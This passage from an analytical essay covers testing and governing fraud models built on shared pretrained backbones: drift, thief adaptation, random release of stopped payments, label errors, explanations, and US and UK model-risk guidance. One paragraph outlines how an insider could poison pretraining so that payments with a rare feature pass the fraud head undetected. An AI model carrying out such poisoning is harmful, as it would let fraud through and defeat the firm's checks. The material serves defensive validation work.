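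Ozechi concludes that these data contain covariate shift but no detectable concept drift. The evidence for stable AUROC is good, but his other test could easily have missed a change. It checked whether the fraud label helps a classifier tell the training period from a later one. Without the label, the classifier was right about 70% of the time. Because under 5% of the payments were fraudulent, using the label to assign every fraud to the right period would have raised its accuracy by little more than a percentage point.

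*Leakage Safe Graph Features for Interpretable Fraud Detection in Temporal Transaction Networks* (2026) reports a much steeper decline. Average precision fell from 0.925 on validation data to 0.537 in a later test period. Fraud had become rarer, which by itself lowers average precision. But AUROC, which doesn't depend on how common fraud is, also fell, from 0.977 to 0.853.

Pretraining can spoil a time-ordered test. *When Graph Structure Becomes a Liability* (2026) criticises earlier studies of Bitcoin fraud because their models could use links between test-period transactions during training. A backbone gains a similar advantage if its pretraining histories overlap with the test period, even if the fraud labels do not. Han and colleagues match each payment with a graph embedding from the appropriate time. Ostroukhov and colleagues pretrained on events from 2023 to 2025 and kept the existing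 split for each task, but they do not state whether the fraud tests came later.

### Whether knowing normal behaviour helps

Pretraining has an advantage when behaviour changes. A firm can update the backbone on last week's payments without waiting weeks for the chargebacks, so the backbone can learn that many customers now use a new travel app. A new kind of fraud might also stand out before anyone has labelled an example. Suppose a million payments include 1,000 frauds of this kind, and 600 of them are among the 20,000 payments most unusual for their cards. Stopping 5,000 of those 20,000 at random would catch about 150 frauds, compared with about five if the 5,000 were chosen at random from all million payments.

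The fraud head still has to give unusual payments a high score. Its weights come from earlier frauds, so it may ignore the embedding feature that makes new frauds unusual. The firm could add a separate alarm for unusual payments, but in this example the alarm would stop 97 honest payments for every three frauds.

Ozechi's results suggest caution in relying on such an alarm. Besides the supervised forest, he tested an isolation forest, which uses no labels and scores a payment by how easily random splits separate it from the others. Between the first and last windows, the area under its precision–recall curve, a measure close to average precision, fell by 46%. Forests trained on later windows declined by similar amounts, including one trained on the last window itself. The fraud had evidently become harder to tell from ordinary payments, and training on newer data did not solve that. A backbone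 might have done better, because it can compare a payment with the same card's history, whereas an isolation forest compares it with everyone else's payments.

Results from forecasting are mixed. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) tested pretrained forecasting models on newly arriving data. Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5, which lead the usual fixed benchmarks, ranked near the bottom of the pretrained models for stability, while Moirai-2.0 ranked first. So pretraining alone does not make a model stable. Ostroukhov and colleagues warn that old events can make a backbone worse because they reflect products and habits that no longer exist.

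Ant's live trial is encouraging but provides little evidence on whether the Antom model gets worse over time. Thieves faced the model's decisions for only about ten weeks, and Han and colleagues report no monthly figures that would show whether its advantage shrank. The model also handled only about 30% of the payments, so a thief who made several attempts would mostly have been learning about the other two models.

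### Imitating an ordinary customer

A model of normal behaviour can also make a thief who behaves normally harder to detect. In the earlier example of card theft, two small purchases at new online shops raised the probability of theft from 0.1% to 78%. Any other kind of payment has a probability of 0.4 on a stolen card and 0.99 on a card that isn't stolen, so each one multiplies the odds of theft by about 0.4. If the thief makes five of these ordinary payments first, the same two purchases raise the probability to only 3.7%.

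The formula is correct for thieves who behave like those in the training data. This thief has changed tactics, so the ordinary payments no longer indicate an honest customer. A better model of normal behaviour could make the problem worse by treating a convincing imitation as stronger evidence of honesty. Retraining the backbone without labels would not correct this, because the early payments really are ordinary. The firm needs to identify some of these accounts as fraudulent and train the fraud head on them.

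Account nurturing works much like this. It takes time and money, and a cardholder may notice the early payments, so it probably suits large thefts better than small ones. Recall measured by number of payments could therefore stay high while losses grow.

### Retries within minutes

Thieves can also adapt during a single attack. Han and colleagues found a cluster of rapid retries in Ant's payment histories, with a median of 4.8 minutes between attempts. That figure comes from 361 pairs of attempts and describes only this cluster.

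No firm can collect labels and retrain a model in 4.8 minutes, so the model has to recognise the attack from the attempts already in its input. If the thief changes cards, the card's history doesn't help, but the device's history may. Antom takes both histories as input, though a specialised fraud model could too.

Rapid retries do not identify fraud by themselves, because honest customers also try again when a payment fails. In *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, He, Han and colleagues (2026) found a pattern of repeated retries in 3.95% of Ant's fraudulent histories and 0.25% of its legitimate ones. If 0.1% of a million histories were fraudulent, the pattern would occur in about 40 fraudulent histories and 2,500 legitimate ones.

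In the same study, researchers trained a program to imitate how fraudsters choose their next payment after a success or a refusal, then used it to generate extra fraud histories to prepare detectors for new variations. At a 2% budget, training on these histories raised the recall of Ant's production detector by 1.62 percentage points. Repeating real frauds raised it by 1.09 points, so the invented variations probably added only a little. Boosted trees gained no recall, and TabFormer, a pretrained transformer, lost 1.61 points. In a 30-day live test of two production models, recall rose from 40.66% to 43.85% and from 41.79% to 44.63%.

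The imitation thieves received simulated refusals from a fixed copy of Ant's existing controls, so they could not respond to the improved detector. The experiment widened the range of known tactics but did not show what real thieves would do next. To simulate that, the researchers would have to let the imitation thieves practise against the improved detector, retrain it on the results and repeat the process.

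### Missing events at Revolut

Revolut's test with late-arriving events measures a different kind of robustness, namely how well the model works when the most recent events are missing. Ostroukhov and colleagues scored the same histories with and without the latest events, leaving out a period as long as the 99.9th percentile of observed delays. Without those events, fraud precision and recall each fell by at most 0.2%, and the two measures for credit scoring fell by at most 0.9%.

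This is evidence that a slow data feed does little harm on average. It doesn't test drift, because both runs covered the same customers, frauds and period, so neither thieves' tactics nor the relation between the remaining events and fraud had changed. The model could also do much worse on rapid attacks with little change in overall recall, if such attacks make up a small part of Revolut's fraud. In Ant's example of three attempts within 120 seconds, a two-minute delay would leave the model without the first two rejections when the third payment arrived.

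### Whether more tasks make a model harder to fool

Mao, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Multitask Learning Strengthens Adversarial Robustness*, argued that training on several tasks protects a model against small, deliberate changes to its input. For each task, a gradient gives how fast the error rises as each part of the input changes. An attacker who wants to fool every task has to follow the average of these gradients, and to the extent that they point in different directions, they cancel out. With *M* tasks whose gradients are equally large and have a correlation of ρ, the model's vulnerability is proportional to

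√((1 + (M − 1)ρ) / M)

With four unrelated tasks, this is half the value for a single task. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 79% of the single-task value, and with a correlation of 1, the extra tasks give no protection.

This argument doesn't apply to most card thieves, who only want a low fraud score and so don't need to fool the routing head too. Mao and colleagues' experiments on single-task attacks are more relevant. They paired each of 11 image tasks with each of the other ten and attacked only the main task, assuming an attacker who had full access to the network and could slightly change every pixel of a photograph. In 90 of the 110 combinations, the model withstood the attack better than one trained on the main task alone. The average relative improvement across all 110 was 10.23%.

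Learning an extra task prevented only a small part of the damage from attacks. On street scenes, a single-task model for outlining objects scored 48.58 on unaltered images and 10.15 under one strong attack. A model that also learned to reconstruct images scored 49.61 and 11.22. Training on attacked images was far more effective. Under another attack, it raised the single-task score from 5.04 to 17.05, while the extra task alone raised it to 6.24. Adding a depth task to the training on attacked images brought the score to 19.45. The main drawback was lower accuracy on unaltered images.

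Ghamizi and colleagues argued in 2022 that the gain from extra tasks is fragile. Mao and colleagues' results suggest that it depends heavily on the combination of tasks. Performance under attack on one depth task improved by 39% when the model also learned to estimate the curvature of surfaces, but worsened by 17% when it also learned to predict shading. Adding routing may therefore help a fraud model resist attacks, while adding recommendations may make it more vulnerable, so a firm would have to test each combination.

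More recent work also focuses on images. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes the benefits for robustness as "quite well-explored" and instead detects attacks by checking whether the outputs of several tasks agree. A payment company could similarly review a payment with a low fraud score if the merchant head assigns the purchase a very low probability. This check would be less useful if one change to the payment caused errors in both heads through their shared backbone.

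No comparable test on payments or other tabular data seems to have been published, and the image results may not carry over. An image attack has to be almost invisible, whereas a thief can choose a different amount, shop or time as long as the fraud remains profitable. But the thief can't freely change a card's past transactions or see the model's gradients, and usually learns only whether a payment succeeded. The closest equivalent to training on attacked images is training on generated fraud, which gave He and colleagues modest and uneven gains.

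### Weaknesses that every head inherits

Let *f(x)* be the embedding of a payment *x*, and *h(f(x))* the score that a head gives it. If a fraudulent payment *x₁* and an honest payment *x₂* have the same embedding, then

h(f(x₁)) = h(f(x₂))

for every possible head. Retraining the fraud head cannot separate the two payments, and neither can the credit head or any new one. The firm has to change the backbone or give the head other inputs. If the embeddings are merely very close, a head can separate them only by giving great weight to a small difference, which is hard to learn from a few hundred frauds.

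Someone could also plant such a fault deliberately. An attacker who can influence pretraining, such as a dishonest employee or supplier, could try to make the backbone represent payments with some rare feature as if they were routine. The attacker would not need access to the fraud head or its labels. When the firm later trains the head on correct labels, it would learn to give routine embeddings low scores, so payments with the rare feature would pass. Ordinary tests would probably miss the fault because their data would contain few or no such payments.

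How much of a fault remains after a firm adapts the model depends on which parts the firm changes. A frozen backbone passes the fault to the head unchanged. Revolut's corrections alter the backbone's calculations and could remove a fault by chance, but training on fraud labels would not specifically correct it unless the labelled data included affected payments. Ant updates its history encoders when it trains on labels but keeps the graph encoder frozen, so a fault in how the model represents links between users would persist. The fraud head also receives the payment's own details and histories, which might compensate for that fault.

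A shared representation can also reveal which tasks it was trained for. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) tested whether an attacker could infer these tasks using only the embeddings a model returned. In one experiment, the model was trained to recognise 70 of 140 topics in posts from a programming forum. An attacker who had only new examples of the same kind did almost as well as one who had examples from the training data. A partner with access to a payment company's embeddings might use the same method to discover which kinds of fraud its model had never been trained to detect. The method requires embeddings, so a card thief who learns only whether each payment succeeds could not use it.

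## What testing and supervision can establish

Stopped payments never produce chargebacks, so a firm lacks some of the outcomes it needs to test a fraud model properly. It has to recover some of them first, preferably without letting in much fraud.

### Releasing some stopped payments at random

In the earlier example, a firm stopped 5,000 payments out of a million, and 600 of those 5,000 were fraudulent. A real firm would not know how many of the stopped payments were fraudulent, only that it had approved 400 frauds, so it could not calculate recall or precision. Those 400 are also a poor basis for comparing the model with a replacement, because the old model missed all of them and any new model that catches a few will look better.

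One remedy is to approve a small random share of the payments that the model wants to stop, then wait for the chargebacks. If the firm releases 1%, it lets 50 payments through and about 6 turn out to be fraudulent. Each released payment represents 100 stopped ones, so the estimate is 6 × 100 = 600. If the firm stops *N* payments, releases *n* of them and a share *p* are fraudulent, the standard error of the estimate is roughly

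SE = N · √(p(1 − p) / n)

which comes to 5,000 × √(0.12 × 0.88 / 50), or 230. Releasing 10% cuts it to 73.

The firm can release some payments with a higher probability than others. Suppose 4,000 of the stopped payments were borderline and included 200 frauds, while the other 1,000 had the highest scores and included 400. The firm might release 10% of the borderline payments and 1% of the others. It then has to weight each fraud it finds by one divided by that payment's chance of release, so a borderline fraud counts as 10 and a high-scoring one as 100. With 20 and 4 frauds in the sample, the estimate is again 600. Without the weights, the firm would scale up 24 frauds among 410 payments to all 5,000 and estimate only 293.

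| Payments released | Frauds admitted | Standard error | Recall, one standard error either way |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of all | 6 | 230 | 48–67% |
| 10% of borderline, 1% of the rest | 24 | 161 | 52–66% |
| 10% of all | 60 | 73 | 57–63% |

If the firm never releases payments above €1,000, the sample tells it nothing about them, and no weighting can make up for that.

At the European average of €76 per fraud, the 60 frauds would cost €4,560 per million payments and the 6 frauds €456, before dispute fees. The firm would also gain 440 or 44 honest sales that it would otherwise have refused. However, if the firm draws a new random number for each attempt, a thief who makes 100 attempts has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Deciding once per device would reduce this risk, but it would make the estimate less precise because attempts from one device tend to be alike.

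A firm can avoid the problem for a time by having a new model score payments without stopping any, as Ant did in the first stage of its live trial. The firm can then observe the outcome of every payment that no other control blocks. In the example, this would let through all 600 frauds, worth about €45,600. This scoring-only period also ends when the model starts making decisions, which is when thieves start to respond to it.

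### Late and wrong labels

Suppose investigators confirm the 600 caught frauds within days by phoning cardholders, but only 70% of the chargebacks on the missed frauds arrive within a month. At that point the firm counts 280 missed frauds instead of 400 and calculates a recall of 68% instead of 60%. If older payments show that 70% is the usual share after a month, the firm can correct the count by dividing 280 by 0.7. The correction fails when a new kind of fraud takes cardholders longer to notice.

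Even very rare mistakes about honest payments matter, because there are so many honest payments. If customers wrongly report 0.02% of the 994,600 approved honest payments as fraud, the firm counts about 200 extra missed frauds, and measured recall falls to 50%.

A firm's own attempts to avoid disputes also change the labels. Stripe can refund an approved payment that later looks suspicious, and merchants can refund customers automatically before a complaint becomes a chargeback. Stripe says its tools for preventing and settling disputes have cut dispute rates by 51% on average, for fraud and other complaints together. If half of the 400 missed frauds were refunded in these ways, a firm that counted only chargebacks would report 75% recall, although the model had caught no more fraud.

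A firm has to decide what counts as fraud before it tests the model. Stripe, for example, separately predicts whether a card is stolen, whether the payment will lead to a fraudulent dispute, and whether the card network will issue an early fraud warning. A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Checking a random sample of labels by hand would show how often they are wrong, at least where the investigator can find out the truth.

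### Tests that average recall leaves out

With good labels, a firm can measure recall on the payments it already has. Because of underspecification, it also needs to test cases where models with equal recall might differ. The Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises British banks, warns in the slides for its *Model Risk Management AI and ML Roundtable* (2025) that firms often test models on clean data and then use them in noisy or adversarial conditions.

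A bank can measure results separately for each market and payment type. PYMNTS recommends testing on ACH and wire transfers and counting the fraudulent dollars that the model flags on each. On Fedwire, the Federal Reserve's system for large transfers, settlement is final, so an accurate alert is of little use if investigators can't act before the bank releases the money. Results for small segments are imprecise. With 50 frauds and a true recall of 60%, the standard error is about 7 percentage points, and reducing it to 2 takes 600 frauds. A firm that tests 40 segments at the 5% significance level should expect about two significant results by chance alone.

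Engineers can retrain the model with different random seeds and compare which payments each version stops. Two versions that each catch 600 of the same 1,000 frauds could have as few as 200 in common. Wide disagreement means that chance decides many individual cases, and the firm could send those cases to an investigator. Agreement is weaker evidence, because every version may have learned the same shortcut. Retraining only the head takes little compute but doesn't reveal variation from pretraining.

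To find out whether a model relies on the merchant's country, engineers can change the country and score the payment again. This tests the existing model directly, but the altered payment may be unrealistic, such as one to a shop in Japan that charges in Danish kroner. Retraining the model without the country field instead shows whether other inputs can replace it.

Engineers can hold one kind of fraud, such as account takeover, out of the training data and measure how much of it the model still detects. A harder test keeps those payments in but labels them legitimate, because new fraud is labelled that way until the chargebacks arrive. Both tests are too easy if the backbone's pretraining histories include the same attacks. Even without that overlap, they use a known kind of fraud, and the next new kind may be less like the fraud in the training data.

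In **shadow running**, a new model scores live payments while the old one makes the decisions. This reveals slow responses, missing inputs and an unexpected number of alerts. To learn about the payments that the old model would stop, the firm still needs to let a random sample of them through.

**Regression tests.** After a backbone update, the firm can rescore a fixed set of payments with every head. Comparing the two versions fraud by fraud is much more sensitive than comparing two separate recall figures. Suppose that, out of 1,000 known frauds, the new version misses 60 that the old one caught and catches 40 that the old one missed. The net loss is 20 frauds, with a standard error of about √(60 + 40), which is 10. If each version had been tested on a different set of 1,000 frauds, the standard error would have been about 22, and the firm could easily have overlooked the loss.

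If each of eight updates makes the model miss 5 more frauds, no single test will raise an alarm, but the model will miss 40 more than it did at the start. The PRA suggests tracking changes that are individually immaterial. A firm could do this by comparing every new version with the one it originally approved. The set of test payments also needs new frauds from time to time, or it will test only for old ones.

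### Explanations of individual scores

An investigator usually wants to know why a model stopped a particular payment. Feature attributions divide the model's score among its inputs. A common kind, the Shapley value, is the average change in the expected score when an input is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the inputs one at a time.

Suppose a model scores payments from new devices 6 and all others 0, ignoring the merchant's country. As in the earlier example, 5,000 of the million payments came from new devices, and these were the only payments to foreign merchants. The average score is 0.03, so the attribution for one of the 5,000 has to account for the 5.97 by which its score exceeds the average.

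If someone reveals the device first, the expected score rises to 6 and the merchant adds nothing. If someone reveals the merchant first, the result depends on how the method fills in the unknown device:

| How the method fills in an unknown input | Credit to the new device | Credit to the foreign merchant |
|---|---|---|
| From payments that match the known input | 2.985 | 2.985 |
| From all payments | 5.97 | 0 |

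The top row assigns half the credit to a field that the model never uses. The bottom row describes the model correctly, but producing it requires scoring foreign purchases from familiar devices, and the training data contained no such purchases. A complicated model's scores for them may be meaningless.

In research reported in the PRA's slides, Ivona Cickovic and Andrea Serafino tested how well Shapley values and other methods rank correlated inputs. They used four types of model and knew the true ranking. In three of the 16 resulting rankings, the input ranked second was really 35th or 36th. The PRA concludes that such techniques are "likely to mislead" about which inputs matter. That is a broad conclusion from one set of rankings, and it concerns the overall importance of inputs rather than the explanation of a single score. But fraud models have many correlated inputs, so the warning seems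 relevant to them.

A shared backbone makes attribution even harder, because the method has to trace the score back through the embedding to events in the customer's history, many of which are correlated. An attribution can still suggest where to look. If it links the score to four recent attempts on the same device, the investigator can remove them, score the payment again and see whether it would have passed. This can show her why the score was high, but not whether the payment was fraudulent.

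### American guidance on model risk

The main American guidance on testing bank models used to be SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency issued in 2011. On April 17, 2026, they and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance applies to statistical models and to AI that is neither generative nor agentic, which would include an ordinary fraud classifier.

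A bank should generally validate a model before first using it. Validation covers the model's design and data, a comparison of its outputs with what happened, and continued monitoring. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from experts who are independent enough to be objective and have the standing to get things changed. If a bank wants to use a model beyond its original purpose, it should consider further analysis of the new use and review its controls.

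The 2026 guidance is not binding, and a bank will not face supervisory criticism merely for departing from it, although the agencies can still act against unsafe practices that result from poor management of model risk. Examiners long treated the 2011 guidance as if it had the force of law, according to Davis Polk, a law firm. The agencies expect the new guidance to matter most for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The 2011 text had no such threshold, according to Management Solutions (2026), a consultancy.

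The guidance excludes generative AI but does not define it, so it is unclear whether some fraud models are covered. Some payment backbones, such as Visa's TransactionGPT, learn to generate future transactions, but a fraud head attached to one returns only a score. In November, the OCC (2026) published a separate framework for examiners that covers AI used in fraud detection. A footnote says the framework is mainly for generative and agentic systems and that the April guidance applies to other models. The April guidance seems the better fit for a fraud score, but a bank could reasonably consult both. The later framework imposes no new requirements either. It includes procedures to suspend an AI system and reverse harmful actions, according to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*. More guidance may follow, since the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that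 the agencies plan to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

Many banks will buy models with shared backbones from vendors. PYMNTS reports that 93% of financial institutions that develop fraud systems in-house also use vendors' technology. The Federal Reserve expects a bank to understand a vendor model's design, development data and performance, but accepts that the vendor may withhold the code and data. A bank without the code and data can at least compare the model's scores with its own fraud outcomes.

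### British guidance

The PRA's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23, sets out five principles. They apply only to firms with permission to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements, which excludes many payment companies.

In October 2025 the PRA discussed AI under these principles with 21 firms, according to the Bank of England's *The PRA holds model risk management roundtable on artificial intelligence* (2025). In its slides, the PRA warns that checking a model every six months may not be enough if the model keeps adjusting itself. It suggests measurable triggers for revalidating a model, a fallback model approved in advance and, in extreme cases, a kill switch. It also says a simpler technique may be better where AI improves performance only a little. Some firms had rated AI models as low in complexity, although their own policies required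 at least medium.

Chargebacks take time to arrive, however often a firm monitors its model. Until they do, the firm has to watch what it can see at once, such as the share of payments above the cutoff, missing inputs and investigators' findings. These checks will reveal a broken data feed within hours, but may miss a thief whose payments look ordinary.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how firms treat customers, published examples of good and poor practice in *AI in financial services* (2026) but proposed no new rules. Some firms had no formal process to test, challenge and approve each use of AI, according to the National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*. The FCA expects firms to stress-test their systems, maintain fallback options and understand how far they depend on a single model, according to The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for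 UK firms* (2026). Firms seem content with this approach, since Breeden and Woods of the Bank of England told the Chancellor that most participants in the Bank's discussions did not yet see a need for detailed rules on AI.

The American guidance and the PRA's slides describe how a firm should test and control a model, but neither sets a minimum recall for fraud detection. A firm could follow the whole process and still have a poor model, though it would be more likely to find out. The EU AI Act's high-risk duties don't fill this gap, because the Act makes an exception for fraud detection.

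### Whether one validation can cover every head

If ten heads share a backbone, a firm would like to validate the backbone once, because many of the checks would be the same for every head. These include checks on the origin of the pretraining data, the handling of late events and the security of the training process. One thorough review may well find more problems than ten hurried ones, and the Federal Reserve's guidance lets banks match the effort to the risk.

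The backbone has no fraud error rate of its own. A validator can measure how well it predicts the next merchant, but cannot tell from that how many frauds the fraud head will catch or which honest customers it will stop. The heads differ in their labels, their cutoffs and the cost of a mistake. The Federal Reserve warns that even a fundamentally sound model carries high risk if misapplied. Low-rank corrections further weaken the case for a single validation, because they change the backbone's calculations for each task.

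Relying on a single validation also means that one missed fault can affect every head. Suppose a backbone has a 5% chance of a serious fault, and the validators miss one fault in five. There is then a 1% chance that an undetected fault affects all ten heads at once. The expected number of heads with an undetected fault is 0.1, the same as for ten separate models with the same odds, but the separate models would almost never all fail together. If one deep review halved the share of faults missed, the expected number would fall to 0.05, and the firm would have to weigh that reduction against the small chance of ten failures at once.

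The Federal Reserve's guidance asks banks to consider aggregate risk from shared data, assumptions and methods, though it does not mention backbones. Mondaq's *Validating Models Under SR 26-2* makes the same point about vendors that several of a bank's models depend on. The PRA says that using the same technique across many portfolios can make the overall risk higher than it appears from any single model.

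It seems most defensible for a firm to reuse evidence about the backbone but assess each head separately. The firm could validate each backbone version once and cite that review in every head's file. Each head would still need its own error rates, segment results, permitted use and monitoring. A new backbone version would reopen all ten files, although a regression test might be enough to close most of them again.

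### An illustrative acceptance plan

This plan is an illustration, and its thresholds are not industry or regulatory standards. A firm handles 3 million online card payments a quarter, of which 3,000 are fraudulent. It wants to use a fraud head on a shared backbone only to stop the 0.5% of payments with the highest scores. In testing, the head found 60% of the fraud.

| Claim | Test | Withdraw if | Fallback |
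|---|---|---|---|
| The head finds at least 55% of fraud | Release 5% of stopped payments at random and wait 120 days | Estimated recall is below 50% | Older tree model for all payments |
| It works in every market | Make the same estimate for each market | Recall is below 40% two quarters running | Older model in that market |
| It finds some fraud of a kind it has no labels for | Retrain without account-takeover labels before launch and after each major change | It finds under 20% of those frauds | Older model until the head passes |
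| Backbone updates do no harm | Rescore 1,000 frauds recorded before the head began stopping payments | The net loss exceeds 20 frauds, against either the current or the first approved version | Current backbone, or the first approved one if the loss built up gradually |
| Inputs and scores are normal | Count payments above a fixed cutoff every day | The share leaves the range 0.3–0.8% | Older model at once |

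The firm stops 15,000 payments a quarter and releases 750 of them, including about 90 frauds worth €6,840. The resulting estimate of recall has a standard error of about 2.4 percentage points. If true recall were 55%, the estimate would fall below 50% about 4% of the time, and the firm would withdraw an acceptable head. If true recall were 45%, the estimate would fall below 50% about 97% of the time. The firm would investigate an estimate between 50% and 55%. In a market with a tenth of the fraud, the standard error is about 7.5 points, so the firm sets a lower threshold there and waits for a second bad quarter.

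The firm should set the thresholds before it sees the results, and someone outside the team that built the head should make the decision. The recall estimate for a quarter arrives about seven months after the quarter began, so until then the firm relies on the daily count, which is quick but crude.

The older model must not use the shared backbone's embeddings. The firm also has to keep refitting it and give it a small share of live payments, so that it is ready to take over.
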